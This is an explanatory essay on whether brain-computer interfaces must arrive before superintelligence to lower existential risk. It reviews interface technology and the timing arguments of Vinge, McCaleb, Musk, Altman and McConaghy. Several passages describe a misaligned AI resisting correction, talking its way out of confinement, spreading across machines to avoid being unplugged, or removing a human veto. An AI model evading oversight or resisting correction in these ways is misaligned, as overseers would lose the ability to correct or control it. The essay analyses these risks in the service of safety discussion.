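# Must brain-computer interfaces come before superintelligence to reduce existential risk?

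## What a brain-computer interface, superintelligence and the control problem are

A brain-computer interface is a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain, writing signals into it, or both. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Interfaces already exist, mostly as medical devices for people with paralysis or other neurological conditions. Superintelligence does not exist, though Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building it. Some technologists and writers on AI safety think that interfaces could make superintelligence less dangerous if they are developed soon enough. Some of the terms needed to judge that idea have no settled meaning.

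### How an interface works

In a brain-computer interface that reads from the brain, a sensor picks up the electrical activity of brain cells, and a computer program called a decoder uses this activity to estimate what the person is trying to do. The estimate then controls an output, such as a pointer on a screen.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes one man who uses such a device at home. He has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. He is paralysed, and only practised listeners can understand his speech. In 2023 surgeons placed four small arrays of 64 electrodes each in his motor cortex, the part of the brain that sends commands for movement. Wires run from the arrays through his skin to computers on a cart. Each of the 256 electrodes is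 a channel, a separate site where a device records or stimulates.

At first, the man moved the pointer by trying to move his right arm and hand as if he were holding a mouse. After a while he stopped thinking about his hand and went by what he called intuition. The electrodes measure voltage, and the software keeps the frequencies in which the pulses of single neurons show up. Every ten milliseconds it sends 256 numbers, one for the signal strength at each electrode, to a small neural network, which outputs a horizontal and a vertical speed for the pointer. A second decoder responds when he tries to squeeze his fist, and clicks when enough of the readings within 70 milliseconds agree.

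Nobody knows in advance which firing pattern means "left" in this man's brain, so the decoder has to learn it from examples in which his intention is already known. To provide them, he chases targets on the screen, and the training procedure assumes that he wants to move towards each target and hold still once he gets there. The decoder learns to match firing patterns to a few intentions that the researchers chose beforehand, which is far from reading minds. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* also points out that the electrodes in systems of this kind intercept a command on its way to the muscles and leave alone the regions where private thought goes on. But it also cites work in which researchers used a brain scanner to reconstruct language that people heard or imagined, though those people could spoil the decoding by thinking of something else.

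Bandwidth is the amount of useful information that passes between brain and computer per second, and it is easy to confuse with the number of channels. With 256 channels, the man steered his pointer at about 2.9 bits per second, equivalent to picking one of seven or eight equally likely options every second. Another decoder used the same electrodes to produce text at an average of 56 words per minute. Since the implant was the same, the difference in what he could communicate came from the decoder and the task.

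To write information into the brain, an electrode passes pulses of current into the tissue, which excite the neurons around it. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method. The currents are on the order of millionths of an ampere, and each pulse is usually paired with an opposite one so that no net charge builds up and harms the tissue. Pulses in the brain area for touch make a person feel tingling, numbness or pressure in some part of the body, and pulses in the area for vision make them see spots of light. Stronger or more frequent pulses generally produce more intense sensations.

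Early researchers described the reach of a pulse by the formula *I* = *kr*², where *I* is the current, *r* the distance from the electrode and *k* a constant, so doubling the reach takes four times the current. Later imaging showed, as Hu and colleagues explain, that the current also excites fibres passing by on their way elsewhere, so the neurons that respond are scattered rather than filling a sphere. An experimenter can set the place, strength and rhythm of the pulses but cannot control what each neuron does.

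That is enough for some fairly subtle effects. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) adjusted their own stimulation, without knowing the settings, until it suited a virtual object. Afterwards, they could match sensations to objects without visual cues more often than chance, and they confused objects with similar tactile qualities. Hu and colleagues still caution that such sensations do not recreate natural sensing. Producing them is also very far from writing a sentence or memory into the brain.

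Some devices both read from the brain and write to it. Adaptive deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, measures a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second deep in the brain that tends to accompany symptoms. It adjusts the stimulating current in response within fractions of a second, without any decision by the patient.

### Restoring a function and exceeding normal ability

Before the operation, the man with ALS could type 6.3 words per minute with a mouse that followed his head. The interface made him about nine times as fast. Card and colleagues say it does not yet match the accuracy and consistency of healthy speech, so it would be a worse way for a healthy person to communicate. The man did much better with the implant than with an eye tracker on a grid of small squares, but the eye tracker, which needs no surgery, was faster when the squares were large.

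Restoration gives back a function that illness or injury took away. Enhancement improves a person's own memory, speed, learning or reasoning, and most of the hopes about superintelligence depend on it. News reports tend to conflate the two, as if a better speech implant for patients were an early version of a device that would improve everyone's mind.

Restoration and enhancement differ in what the device has to supply. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* compares a speech implant to mending "a broken wire between intention and action". The motor cortex still produces the command, and the device only has to carry it. An enhancement device would have to add something that the brain does not produce by itself, and the brain would have to make use of it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, saw this difficulty early, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought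 that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. But he judged a fast link "vastly more intractable" if it were added to the brain's existing paths instead of taking one over.

Success at restoration is therefore rather weak evidence that enhancement is near. It is still some evidence, because both need durable electrodes, safe surgery and good decoders, and spending on patients funds all three.

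Two other ideas often come up in the same discussions. A merge is meant to join a person and an AI system so closely that they act as one agent, which would go well beyond giving someone a quicker memory. Whole brain emulation would run a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil described it in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) as a computer that can do basically anything a human can. Since 1999, he has expected it to arrive by 2029.

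A system that outperforms everyone at some tasks, or even many, is not superintelligent if people remain better at much of the rest. Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, a humanlike mind that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind that is qualitatively better. He explained the difference by saying that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years may still not arrive at one human insight.

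Takeoff is the passage from AGI to superintelligence. The reason to expect one goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work will also design better machines than people can, and those machines will design still better ones. Vinge could imagine the human era ending within a month or two of the start of takeoff, or even a day or two. Altman expects a gradual takeoff, with people adapting as it happens. A slow takeoff would leave people years to react, and perhaps time for AGI to help with the interface, while a fast one would leave almost no time for either.

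Writers agree that the singularity would be a period of very fast change that follows once AI improves AI, but they disagree about nearly everything else. Vinge defined it as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any route, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expects it in 2045. On Science Friday he described it as the time when people connect their brains to computers in the cloud, while in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* he described 2045 as the point "where we no longer have control of AI".

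Others say it has already begun. Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI and the interface company Neuralink, said in January 2026 that humanity had entered the singularity, which he called a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). In July Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). He had written in his essay a year earlier that the takeoff had already started. He called the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version" of self-improvement there and granted that no system was rewriting its own code unaided, though Fortune (2025) took him to mean that AI had begun to improve itself. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, rejects the claim that the singularity has arrived and adds that nobody knows what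 the word means.

He has a point, and it matters especially here because a claim about order needs dates for AGI and for superintelligence, which the word "singularity" doesn't supply. If Musk is right about the date, the demand that interfaces come before the singularity is already too late. The demand makes no sense on Kurzweil's first description, in which the arrival of the interface is the singularity. In the passage of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* that Publishers Weekly quotes, superhuman AI helps to engineer the interfaces, so the technologies come in the opposite order. Altman also imagines high-bandwidth interfaces as one of the things that AI-driven research might deliver by about 2035. Vinge counted intimate links between people and computers among four routes to the singularity, so in his sense an early interface could bring it about.

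### The control problem

The control problem is how people can ensure that an AI more capable than they are acts as they intend or can still be corrected. It can arise even if the AI is not malicious. Altman gives the social media feed as a familiar, small-scale example.

Suppose engineers want to build a feed that people will be glad to have read. That is hard to measure, so they have the software rank posts by how long they keep people scrolling, which is easy to measure and often goes along with interest. The software tries many rankings and keeps the ones that work. Some of these promote good writing, but others promote quarrels and alarm, which keep people scrolling when they would, on reflection, rather have stopped. Those rankings score well even though the engineers never wanted them, and as the software gets better at predicting people, the gap between a high score and what the engineers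 wanted can grow. Saying that an AI system "pursues a goal" is shorthand for roughly this process, in which training pushes the system's behaviour towards a measure, whatever its makers intended.

A company that earns money from users' attention may be getting what it wants from a feed that fails those users. The phrase "what people intend" doesn't specify which people. Altman defines the alignment problem by what "we collectively really want" over the long term, which requires much more than obedience to an owner.

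Engineers who dislike what a feed does can change the measure it optimizes or switch it off. They may not be able to do either with a system more capable than its overseers. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

One approach to the control problem is alignment, which means making the goals an AI system pursues match what people want it to pursue. If the match were complete and lasting, nobody would have to intervene. Another approach is for people to keep the ability to inspect, stop, retrain or replace a system that has gone wrong. This approach tolerates mistakes at the start, but someone must later notice them, understand them and act in time, and the system must not prevent that person from doing so. Researchers call a system that accepts such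 correction corrigible.

Vinge doubted early forms of both. He thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being held prisoner by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half a minute or so that passed for the guards, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release. Vinge simply assumed the factor of a million, though, and confinement is only one way to control a system. His argument about competition has held up better, and it doesn't depend on any such number.

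The two approaches are linked. A system with a wrong goal will usually be less successful at achieving that goal if people change the system, so a capable one has a reason to avoid correction. Overseers would want to find the error while they are still more capable than the system, or at least not hopelessly behind it, which is why the idea of making people more capable is appealing.

### Existential risk

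An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002. The second kind of risk includes futures in which people survive, and the usual example is a totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove. Tyrannies so far have ended through defeat, revolt, or fights over succession after a ruler's death. A government that could prevent all of these might last indefinitely. Vinge, thinking of how humans treat animals, suspected that extinction might not be the most frightening outcome.

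A device that reads from and writes to the brain could be useful to a tyrannical government, so the technology might lower the risk from AI while raising the risk of permanent tyranny. Saying that it "reduces existential risk" must therefore mean that it lowers the total probability of such catastrophes, even if one of them becomes more likely.

If a brain-computer interface can reduce total existential risk at all, there may be a deadline after which it no longer can. The deadline for a device that gives people faster access to information may differ from the deadline for one that fully merges them with AI. The question is whether an interface's ability to make superintelligence safer depends on which of the two arrives first.

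## What the timing argument claims and who has made it

People who say that brain-computer interfaces must arrive before superintelligence often mean different things, and many don't explain their reasoning. Software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb explained his in *We have to Upgrade* (2023), a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI risk. He wrote for readers who already shared his expectations about AGI, so he stated most of his premises without defending them at length.

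### The argument in numbered steps

McCaleb listed four premises and drew a conclusion about what people have to become. Getting from there to a deadline for interfaces takes a few more steps, some of which he mentioned only in passing. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. AGI is coming, whatever anyone does.
2. People with unaided brains will lose control soon after AGI arrives.
3. AI will not stay aligned with what people care about. Alignment might hold for a while, but not in a system that is far smarter than people and develops on its own.
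4. Even if step 2 or step 3 is wrong, people are not wise enough to handle AI that powerful.
5. So there is no good outcome for people unless they become superintelligent themselves.
6. A brain-computer interface can make them superintelligent, and sooner than any other method.
7. People can upgrade themselves only while they are still in control.
8. So people must have the interface before they lose control.

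The first four steps each rule out a way that things might go well without upgrading people. McCaleb rejects the possibilities that people will decline to build AGI, that they will build it and supervise it, or that they will build it so well that it needs no supervision. He then argues that even an obedient AI would end in disaster, because some of the people giving it orders would be awful and would have far more leverage than they do now. He is left with changing people themselves as the only option.

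McCaleb argues by elimination, so his conclusion depends on ruling out each alternative. He writes that AGI "seems inevitable" and keeping control "seems impossible", but that alignment only seems "very hard". If alignment is very hard but possible, "no good outcome" is too strong a conclusion. One commenter under the post also doubted that alignment would be unstable. A system that started with the right goals and was much smarter than people would have reason to preserve those goals. The same reasoning explains why a system with the wrong goals would be hard to correct, so anyone who uses it to show the danger has to accept it here too. It doesn't explain how to get the goals right in the first place.

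McCaleb offers little support for step 6. He wrote that he was not sure how the upgrade would work, but that companies like Neuralink felt like steps in that direction. He thought uploading (whole brain emulation) was further off.

McCaleb gives no separate argument for step 7, but the steps about control and alignment easily supply one. If people no longer control AI and it doesn't care about them, nobody is left who would give them the upgrade. The step about wisdom doesn't support step 7 in the same way. If alignment succeeds and human folly is the only problem, a helpful AI could design the interface after superintelligence arrives, and the deadline would be when a reckless owner first does irreparable harm. So a reader convinced only that people are unwise would need a further argument to accept McCaleb's deadline.

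McCaleb expected that, unless something changed, people would lose control before they could upgrade. He wrote the post to recruit people to prevent this.

### Must, soon, or the sooner the better

McCaleb's deadline for brain-computer interfaces is the loss of control, which he expects a few years after AGI. Others set the deadline at the arrival of superintelligence, allow some time after that, or set no deadline. These claims differ in strength and need different support.

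| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The interface must come before superintelligence. | Every other way to a good outcome fails, the interface can make people capable enough, and it can no longer lower the risk once superintelligence exists. |
| The interface must come before superintelligence or soon after. | Every other way fails and the interface works, but people keep some control for a while, or the AI stays friendly for long enough, to let them use it. |
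| The earlier the interface comes, the better. | An interface lowers the risk at least a little, hurrying brings it forward, and hurrying does less harm than good. |

The words "or soon after" could add years to the deadline if the takeoff is slow, but almost nothing if it is over in a month or two, because nobody could develop a device, implant it and learn to use it in that time.

The argument is also ambiguous about what the interface contributes. The interface is necessary if there is no good outcome without it, sufficient if it would secure a good outcome by itself, and helpful if it makes a good outcome more likely. McCaleb claims that superintelligent people are necessary, which makes the interface necessary only if nothing else can produce them. His claim also doesn't show that an interface would help. If people need to become superintelligent and no interface can make them so, the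 first five steps are a reason to despair or to delay AI, but not to build interfaces.

The claim that an interface would help is much easier to defend than the claim that it must come first. It does not require that AGI is inevitable or that alignment is hopeless. In an invented example, an interface that arrives in time would cut the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and extra funding would raise the chance of its arriving in time from 5% to 8%. The funding would then lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 points (3% of ten). With all of humanity at stake, that could be worth a great deal of money. But if the same money spent on alignment would gain 0.5 points, or if hurrying the interface added 0.4 points of risk from tyranny, there would be no case for hurrying. Whether to hurry therefore depends on comparing the benefits with the risks and with other uses of the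 money, so this argument does not show that an interface must come first.

### From Vinge to the interface companies

Vinge (1993) wrote about using technology to raise human intelligence long before any of the companies now working on interfaces existed. In *Technological Singularity*, he called this intelligence amplification and treated it as a separate road to the singularity. He thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He meant much more than brain implants. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His list of projects included teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, software for groups, and the internet, with direct links to the brain only near the end.

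In the abstract of the original paper, Vinge asked whether people could guide events so that they might survive. He didn't think they could stop the singularity, since any government that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. But he thought small actions could influence how it began, though he warned that it may not be clear which actions are right. He had hoped that amplification would prove clearly safer than AI, but reported that it hadn't. He wrote that it would create "a rather sinister elite" of creatures that had evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign. He was sure only that these proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. This is the weakest claim in the table, if it counts as one at all, and Vinge attached no deadline to it.

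Musk has been far more definite about the remedy. He co-founded Neuralink in 2016 and said in a 2018 television interview that people must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports his reasons. One was that humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into a few small habitats, and AI might do the same to humans. Another was that governments and large corporations might monopolize digital intelligence, which Neuralink would "democratize". A monopoly is a different danger because it could arise even if the AI obeys its owners perfectly, and an interface would help against it only if a great many people had one.

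Musk thought the technology was "probably on the order of a decade" away, which would mean about 2028, but he did not say when it would be too late. In 2026 he again gave no deadline. According to a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by Mint, he said he would ramp up production of Neuralink's chips that year to make sure humans could keep pace with superintelligent systems that might go awry. That doesn't explain what a person who kept pace would do about a system that had gone awry. The columnist complains of "grandiose visions built on conviction rather than strong evidence", which seems a fair description of the safety claim, though she grants that enhancement is technically plausible.

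The column also describes how Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's programme to build superintelligence, wants to put off having children until Neuralink or something like it can augment them, because young brains adapt more easily. Neuralink's head surgeon, Matthew MacDougall, has suggested that Wang may be counting on capabilities that don't work as he imagines. Even if they did, the children would need many years to grow up before they could help control an AI.

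Altman's best-known statement, the 2017 essay *The Merge*, reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merge between 2025 and 2075. He was describing other people's guesses, though people sometimes cite the range as his own forecast of when interfaces will arrive. The range also covers two alternatives, one in which humans and machines merge and one in which AI or a genetically enhanced species surpasses humans. The timing argument depends on which happens first, and a single fifty-year range for both doesn't indicate the order.

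Altman wanted a merge because he thought that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, since only one of them can be. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", with everyone on one team and caring about everyone else. If that worked, it would nearly be sufficient, since there would be no separate AI left to control. But his essay doesn't explain how joining people to machines would make them care about one another. Humans are already a single species, and they regularly fight over dominance. Altman also used "merge" broadly enough to cover both electrodes in the brain and everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and he thought it had begun some years earlier, with phones and social media feeds. A merge that is already under way has no deadline in the ordinary sense. In 2025 he still wrote that "the merge happens slowly", a line quoted in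 TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*.

In January 2026 OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, which is developing brain-computer interfaces. Altman himself started the company, and it competes with Musk's Neuralink (Bowden, 2026, *Sam Altman's Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) says that computing progresses each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". That is a reason to expect a useful product, but it has no bearing on whether people could correct an AI that did not do what they wanted. In May, Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The philosopher Torres (2026) quotes this remark in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* but doesn't believe it, because in Altman's most ambitious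 version of the merge people upload their brains to the cloud. Torres thinks this would create a new species that replaces the old one.

Of the technologists who make the argument, the AI entrepreneur Trent McConaghy comes closest to spelling it out. He calls his position "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism, a variation on effective accelerationism, which wants technology in general to advance faster. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy compares people facing superintelligence to ants facing people. Humans wouldn't make themselves stupider because ants asked them to, and he sees no guarantee that a superintelligence would respect human rights. He says the probability that it would is perhaps 10% or perhaps 90%, but the chance that it wouldn't is large enough to act on.

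Like McCaleb, McConaghy argues by elimination, rejecting the alternatives one at a time in his slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He argues that people can't unplug a superintelligence because it would be clever enough to spread itself over many machines, and that confining it more securely fails because humans are gullible. Slowing down fails, he says, because there are no brakes, and he explains on the podcast that a single country or company that carried on could dominate the rest. In his view, restrictions added to a finished AI fail because people keep finding ways around them. He responds to the idea of having an AGI solve the problem with a picture of a clown.

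McConaghy gives no objection, however, to one alternative on his list, which is to align an AI while it is growing. He asks whether anyone can align something a thousand times smarter than people, and answers that one should start with something as smart as people. He then proposes "a competitive substrate", meaning that human minds should run increasingly on the same kind of hardware as AI. Consumers would buy better and better interfaces until the electronic part of each person's mind outweighed the biological part, and eventually the biological part would disappear.

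The host introduces McConaghy's essay as putting superintelligence three to ten years away. To compete with it, people would need to be superintelligent by about the same time, so his deadline falls at superintelligence or shortly after it. He trusts the market to meet that deadline, and expects that if Western governments won't allow implants for healthy people, smaller, more ambitious countries will. He argues that the same competition between countries prevents anyone from slowing AI down.

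The most detailed recent case is a series of LessWrong posts, begun in May 2026, on raising the intelligence of a small number of people. The writer agrees with the AI-safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth that practically no alignment approach devised by present-day civilization will work for superintelligence. That view is more pessimistic than McCaleb's "very hard", but the proposed remedy doesn't require enhancing everyone. A few people might be enough if they were three to six standard deviations above the most capable people alive in the abilities that matter. One of them might negotiate a pause in AI development, or find the mathematical account of corrigibility that researchers lack. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, but the proposal calls for people at least that far above the most capable alive. No such person exists to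 observe, so any account of what one could do is a guess.

This is the strictest deadline of all, because the enhanced people would have to finish their work before superintelligence arrived. The interface would therefore have to come first by however many years their training and research take. The writer doesn't claim that the interface would be sufficient, and estimates that if the hardware existed, a group of ten people with implants would have about a 30% chance of doing something decisive. The writer also disagrees with McConaghy about the market, because companies are building medical devices with a few thousand channels at most, and that business gives them no reason to build the far denser devices that enhancement would need.

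*A Path to BCI for All*, from the company e184, includes little of this reasoning. It describes interfaces as a way to "keep up with artificial intelligence" and to preserve "our voice in the future" for nine billion people. The first product would be a general-purpose device, worn outside the skull, that lets a user send a text or an image to an AI by thinking of it. It would not write to the brain, because the company says it is unclear how that would work. The company also says that no sensor available today is good enough. The AI would receive the same prompt that a keyboard would have sent, perhaps a little sooner. The company may well go further later, but it gives no mechanism by which the device would make AI safer and no date by which it would have to exist.

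### From "AI will outmatch people" to "people need an interface"

The comparisons with gorillas and ants support the claim that the less capable side tends to do badly, but they don't support any particular remedy, including a faster connection between human brains and AI.

One alternative to building interfaces first is to delay superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to put it off until 2040. The group agrees with much of the first step in McCaleb's argument, since it accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence, but it thinks they can slow it down. Delay is compatible with developing interfaces, and McCaleb himself lists slower AI research among the things that would give people more time to upgrade. But one commenter on his post, who had begun a neuroscience doctorate to work on enhancement and then left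 it for AI safety, thought that a given amount of effort would delay superintelligence by more than it would speed up enhancement. If that is right, even someone who accepts all eight steps of McCaleb's argument should work on delay first. Delay would also give alignment researchers more time, and if they succeeded, the interface would no longer be necessary.

Even if people do need to become more capable, that doesn't establish that interfaces are the way to do it. Another commenter on McCaleb's post doubted that they were, because much of the variation in human ability comes from early brain development, which a device implanted in an adult can't change. The same commenter thought that whole brain emulation would probably be far more powerful, and that genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect. Patients already use interfaces, and companies can make money from them. These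 advantages matter to some extent when time is short, but they don't show that interfaces would make people capable enough.

More capable people would also have to keep up with an AI that is improving quickly. The commenter who preferred emulation estimated that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with AGI for a few weeks or months at most. If that is right, the benefit would have to come from better decisions at the beginning, above all from aligning the first AGI successfully. Enough people would then need the interface before AGI existed, so the usual deadline of "before superintelligence" would be too late.

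The fourth premise, about wisdom, also raises a problem for the remedy. If the danger is that awful people will have more power, giving people more power is an odd response. McCaleb recognized this and wrote that nobody should want "super powerful humans without an increase in wisdom". He called for methods of treating trauma and reducing fear alongside the interface. But faster recall or a better link to a computer would help a tyrant as much as anyone else, and the argument includes no reason to expect wisdom to arrive at the same time as the hardware.

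Finally, the argument does not specify which humans would upgrade. Ten upgraded researchers might be enough to solve a technical problem, but they would do nothing about the monopoly on intelligence that worries Musk, and they could easily become the elite that Vinge feared. Torres expects the rich to keep the merge for themselves. e184 wants to reach everyone and compares its task to the spread of mobile phones, which took fifty years, though it hopes to be quicker. Ten volunteers could have implants long before nine billion people had any interface, so two people who both say that the interface must come first may mean dates decades apart.

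## What the interface is meant to do, and how early each use needs it

How early an interface has to arrive depends on what people would use it for. In 2021 the philosopher Robert Long sorted the ways interfaces might make AI safer into enhancement, merge and alignment aid. An alignment aid would leave people as they are and use recordings from their brains to train AI. Long also listed mind-reading and faster progress in neuroscience as possibilities to look into. Mind-reading might help governments agree on a treaty, and faster progress in neuroscience might lead to whole brain emulation.

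Each use has a lead time, which is how long before its deadline a working device has to exist. The lead time covers everything that must happen between the first suitable device and the intended benefit.

### Enhanced researchers and negotiators

The case for enhancement starts from the view that the people now working on alignment are not capable enough to solve it. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the blogger tsvibt thinks that creating AGI safely will probably require solving philosophical problems that no one alive can solve in the few decades left. tsvibt wants there to be many people seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. Only about one birth in a trillion would produce such a person by chance, and only a little over a hundred billion people have ever lived.

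It isn't obvious how electrodes would make anyone better at alignment research. niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021) lists quick look-up of facts, better long-term memory, room for about eleven items in working memory instead of seven, and handing simple mental tasks over to a computer. Some of these are little more than conveniences. Tim Urban's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), a Wait But Why post about Musk's plans, sorts access to online knowledge into four levels, with help from the technologist Ramez Naam. At the lowest level, the answer to a question appears as text in the mind's eye. At the next, it comes back after a second like a memory, and at the third it is there whenever the person wants it. At the top level, someone who downloaded *Moby-Dick* would understand it as well as someone who had read it. Naam thought this level would take a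 very long time, if it ever came. But alignment research needs the top level, since researchers can already look things up.

tsvibt has a more basic objection to linking brains with computers. Somebody has to program the computer, and nobody knows how to write code that transforms neural signals in ways a brain would find useful. Brain tissue does know how to use signals from other brain tissue, so tsvibt (2022), in *Prosthetic connectivity*, suggested connecting a brain to itself. Electrodes in one area would detect when neurons fire, wires would carry the signal to a distant area, and electrodes there would excite other neurons. Long-distance fibres already fill more than half of the cerebrum, which suggests that evolution ran out of room for them, and wires might take up less space. Surgeons would switch on only a few connections at a time, so that the brain could adapt and any problem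 would show up while it was small.

A few thousand extra connections probably wouldn't have a noticeable effect on a brain, because more than 200 million fibres already join its two halves. tsvibt guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would require more than a million, while current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Tens of thousands might be enough if they joined areas that have almost no direct link now. For instance, signals from the areas for abstract thought could feed into the visual cortex, which might let people perceive patterns in their own thinking. The brain may also already have all the connections it can use. tsvibt calls the idea pure speculation and puts far more hope in genetic engineering, though the engineered children would have to grow up first. Musk gave that delay of twenty years as his reason for choosing interfaces over genetics.

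tsvibt estimates that linking two people's brains might take about a hundred times fewer connections. *Telepathy Is (Algorithmically) Easy* (2026), part of the LessWrong series that proposes enhancing a group of ten, describes how people might learn to use such a link. It assumes hardware with about a million times the resolution of a 256-channel implant. Each person first wears a virtual-reality headset and a suit that simulates touch, while software learns which brain activity goes with which sensation. Over the next few months, the software learns to predict what the person is about to say or write. A translation program then connects two people, who talk aloud while also trying to send each other their thoughts directly. When one misunderstands, the other corrects the mistake in speech, and both get better at sending and receiving. The writer expects that after about four months they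 will communicate better than unaided speech allows, and that after a year, in the most favourable cases, they will be more like one mind than two.

The writer gives this scheme about a 45% chance of failing entirely even with the right hardware, which may be too low. Asked for evidence that software can predict speech seconds ahead, the writer cited a study with an accuracy of 45%. The same study had reached 68% without the delay, but a commenter pointed out that the decoder only had to pick which of ten short phrases the person was about to say. The writer then admitted misreading how the decoder worked. A new idea in mathematics would be much harder to predict than one of ten phrases. The writer also names psychosis as a main risk and is only about 75% confident of preventing its immediate effects.

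Even if all this works, the device is only the start. Suppose alignment needs ten years of work by enhanced researchers, and recovery from surgery and training take two. Then the device must exist twelve years before the deadline:

lead time = recovery and training + work = 2 + 10 = 12 years

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how long alignment would take people who don't yet exist. In this example, the lead time depends most on how fast the researchers work. Halving the training time would shorten it only to eleven years, while doubling the researchers' speed would shorten it to seven. For a 2040 deadline, the device would have to be ready for healthy volunteers by 2028 in the original example and by 2033 with the faster researchers.

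The deadline for this use also falls before superintelligence if enhancement helps mainly with the first decisions about AGI. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, made that point under McCaleb's post in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023). If AGI's builders settle its design two years before superintelligence arrives, a twelve-year lead time means the device must exist fourteen years before superintelligence.

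Enhanced negotiators would need less lead time, because they would only have to secure a pause. With two years for recovery and training and two for the talks, they would need four years. A pause would also give everyone else more time. If the device arrived five years before superintelligence was due, enhanced researchers would have three years to work after their training, but a ten-year pause would give them thirteen. This approach depends on whether a much cleverer person could persuade rival governments to stop, and it is far from clear that a lack of cleverness prevents them from stopping now.

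AE Studio, the software company behind *The Neglected Approaches Approach* (2023), set out in 2016 to earn money from consulting and start-ups and invest it in interfaces, partly to make people intelligent and wise enough to solve alignment. As the expected date of AGI moved closer, the company reconsidered and took up alignment research itself. That change makes sense if AGI is expected before the interfaces could be ready to help.

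### Merging with AI

In Musk's version of the merge, as Wait But Why reports it, the brain already has two layers. The limbic system produces urges such as hunger and fear, and the cortex does most of the thinking. An interface would add a digital "tertiary layer" and connect it to a personal AI system in the cloud. Musk believes people would experience the AI's ideas as their own, just as they experience hunger as their own and not their limbic system's. Tim Urban, who writes the blog, thought one night that he understood how he would be the AI, but he couldn't explain it clearly to a friend the next day and became confused himself.

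Musk's safety argument depends on bandwidth. He says people typing with two thumbs are so slow that an AI would just go on without them. He argues that the slower the connection, the more separate the AI remains and the more likely it is to turn on people, while a fast enough connection would make it part of them. Billions of people joined to AI this way would make decisions about the future together, and a would-be dictator would face many others with the same powers. This requires an interface that both reads from and writes to much of the brain. Musk spoke of raising bandwidth by "orders of magnitude" without giving a figure, and he granted that this would not solve every problem.

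He was also loose about the deadline, saying that people shouldn't develop superintelligence "too far before" they have a merged interface, which allows the interface to come slightly after superintelligence. But getting from a first working device to billions of users would take a long time. If surgeons could implant it in 100 million people a year, a generous figure for brain surgery, the first billion would take ten years. Distribution would then account for most of the lead time.

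niplav looked for a clear explanation of how a merge would make AI safe, could not find one, and worked out some possibilities. They differ in what the person would contribute to the AI system: values, cognition or policies.

A person would contribute values by looking at outcomes that the AI system proposes while the interface reads from the brain how desirable each one seems. The system would then search for ways to bring about the outcomes with the highest ratings. The interface only needs to read from the brain for this, and each rating is a few bits, so a keyboard could do much of the same job. Reading a person's values directly from the brain would be more ambitious. niplav doubts that this is possible, because the brain probably doesn't separate what a person ultimately wants from the means of getting it.

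To contribute cognition, people would take over the part of the AI system's thinking that is most likely to go wrong. In niplav's example, people with interfaces would make the long-term plans and the AI system would handle the short term. A plan contains far more information than a rating, and the person would also have to take in what the AI system knows, so this kind of merge needs high bandwidth for both reading from and writing to the brain.

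A policy here is whatever determines which action an AI system takes in a given situation. A person would contribute policies either by overruling the system's choices or by having the system draw its choices directly from activity in some part of their brain. The interface would have to read brain activity quickly enough for the person to intervene before the system acts, and the person would need some way to follow what the system is doing. niplav expects an AI system with different goals to have a strong reason to remove this veto, so such a merge may not give people control.

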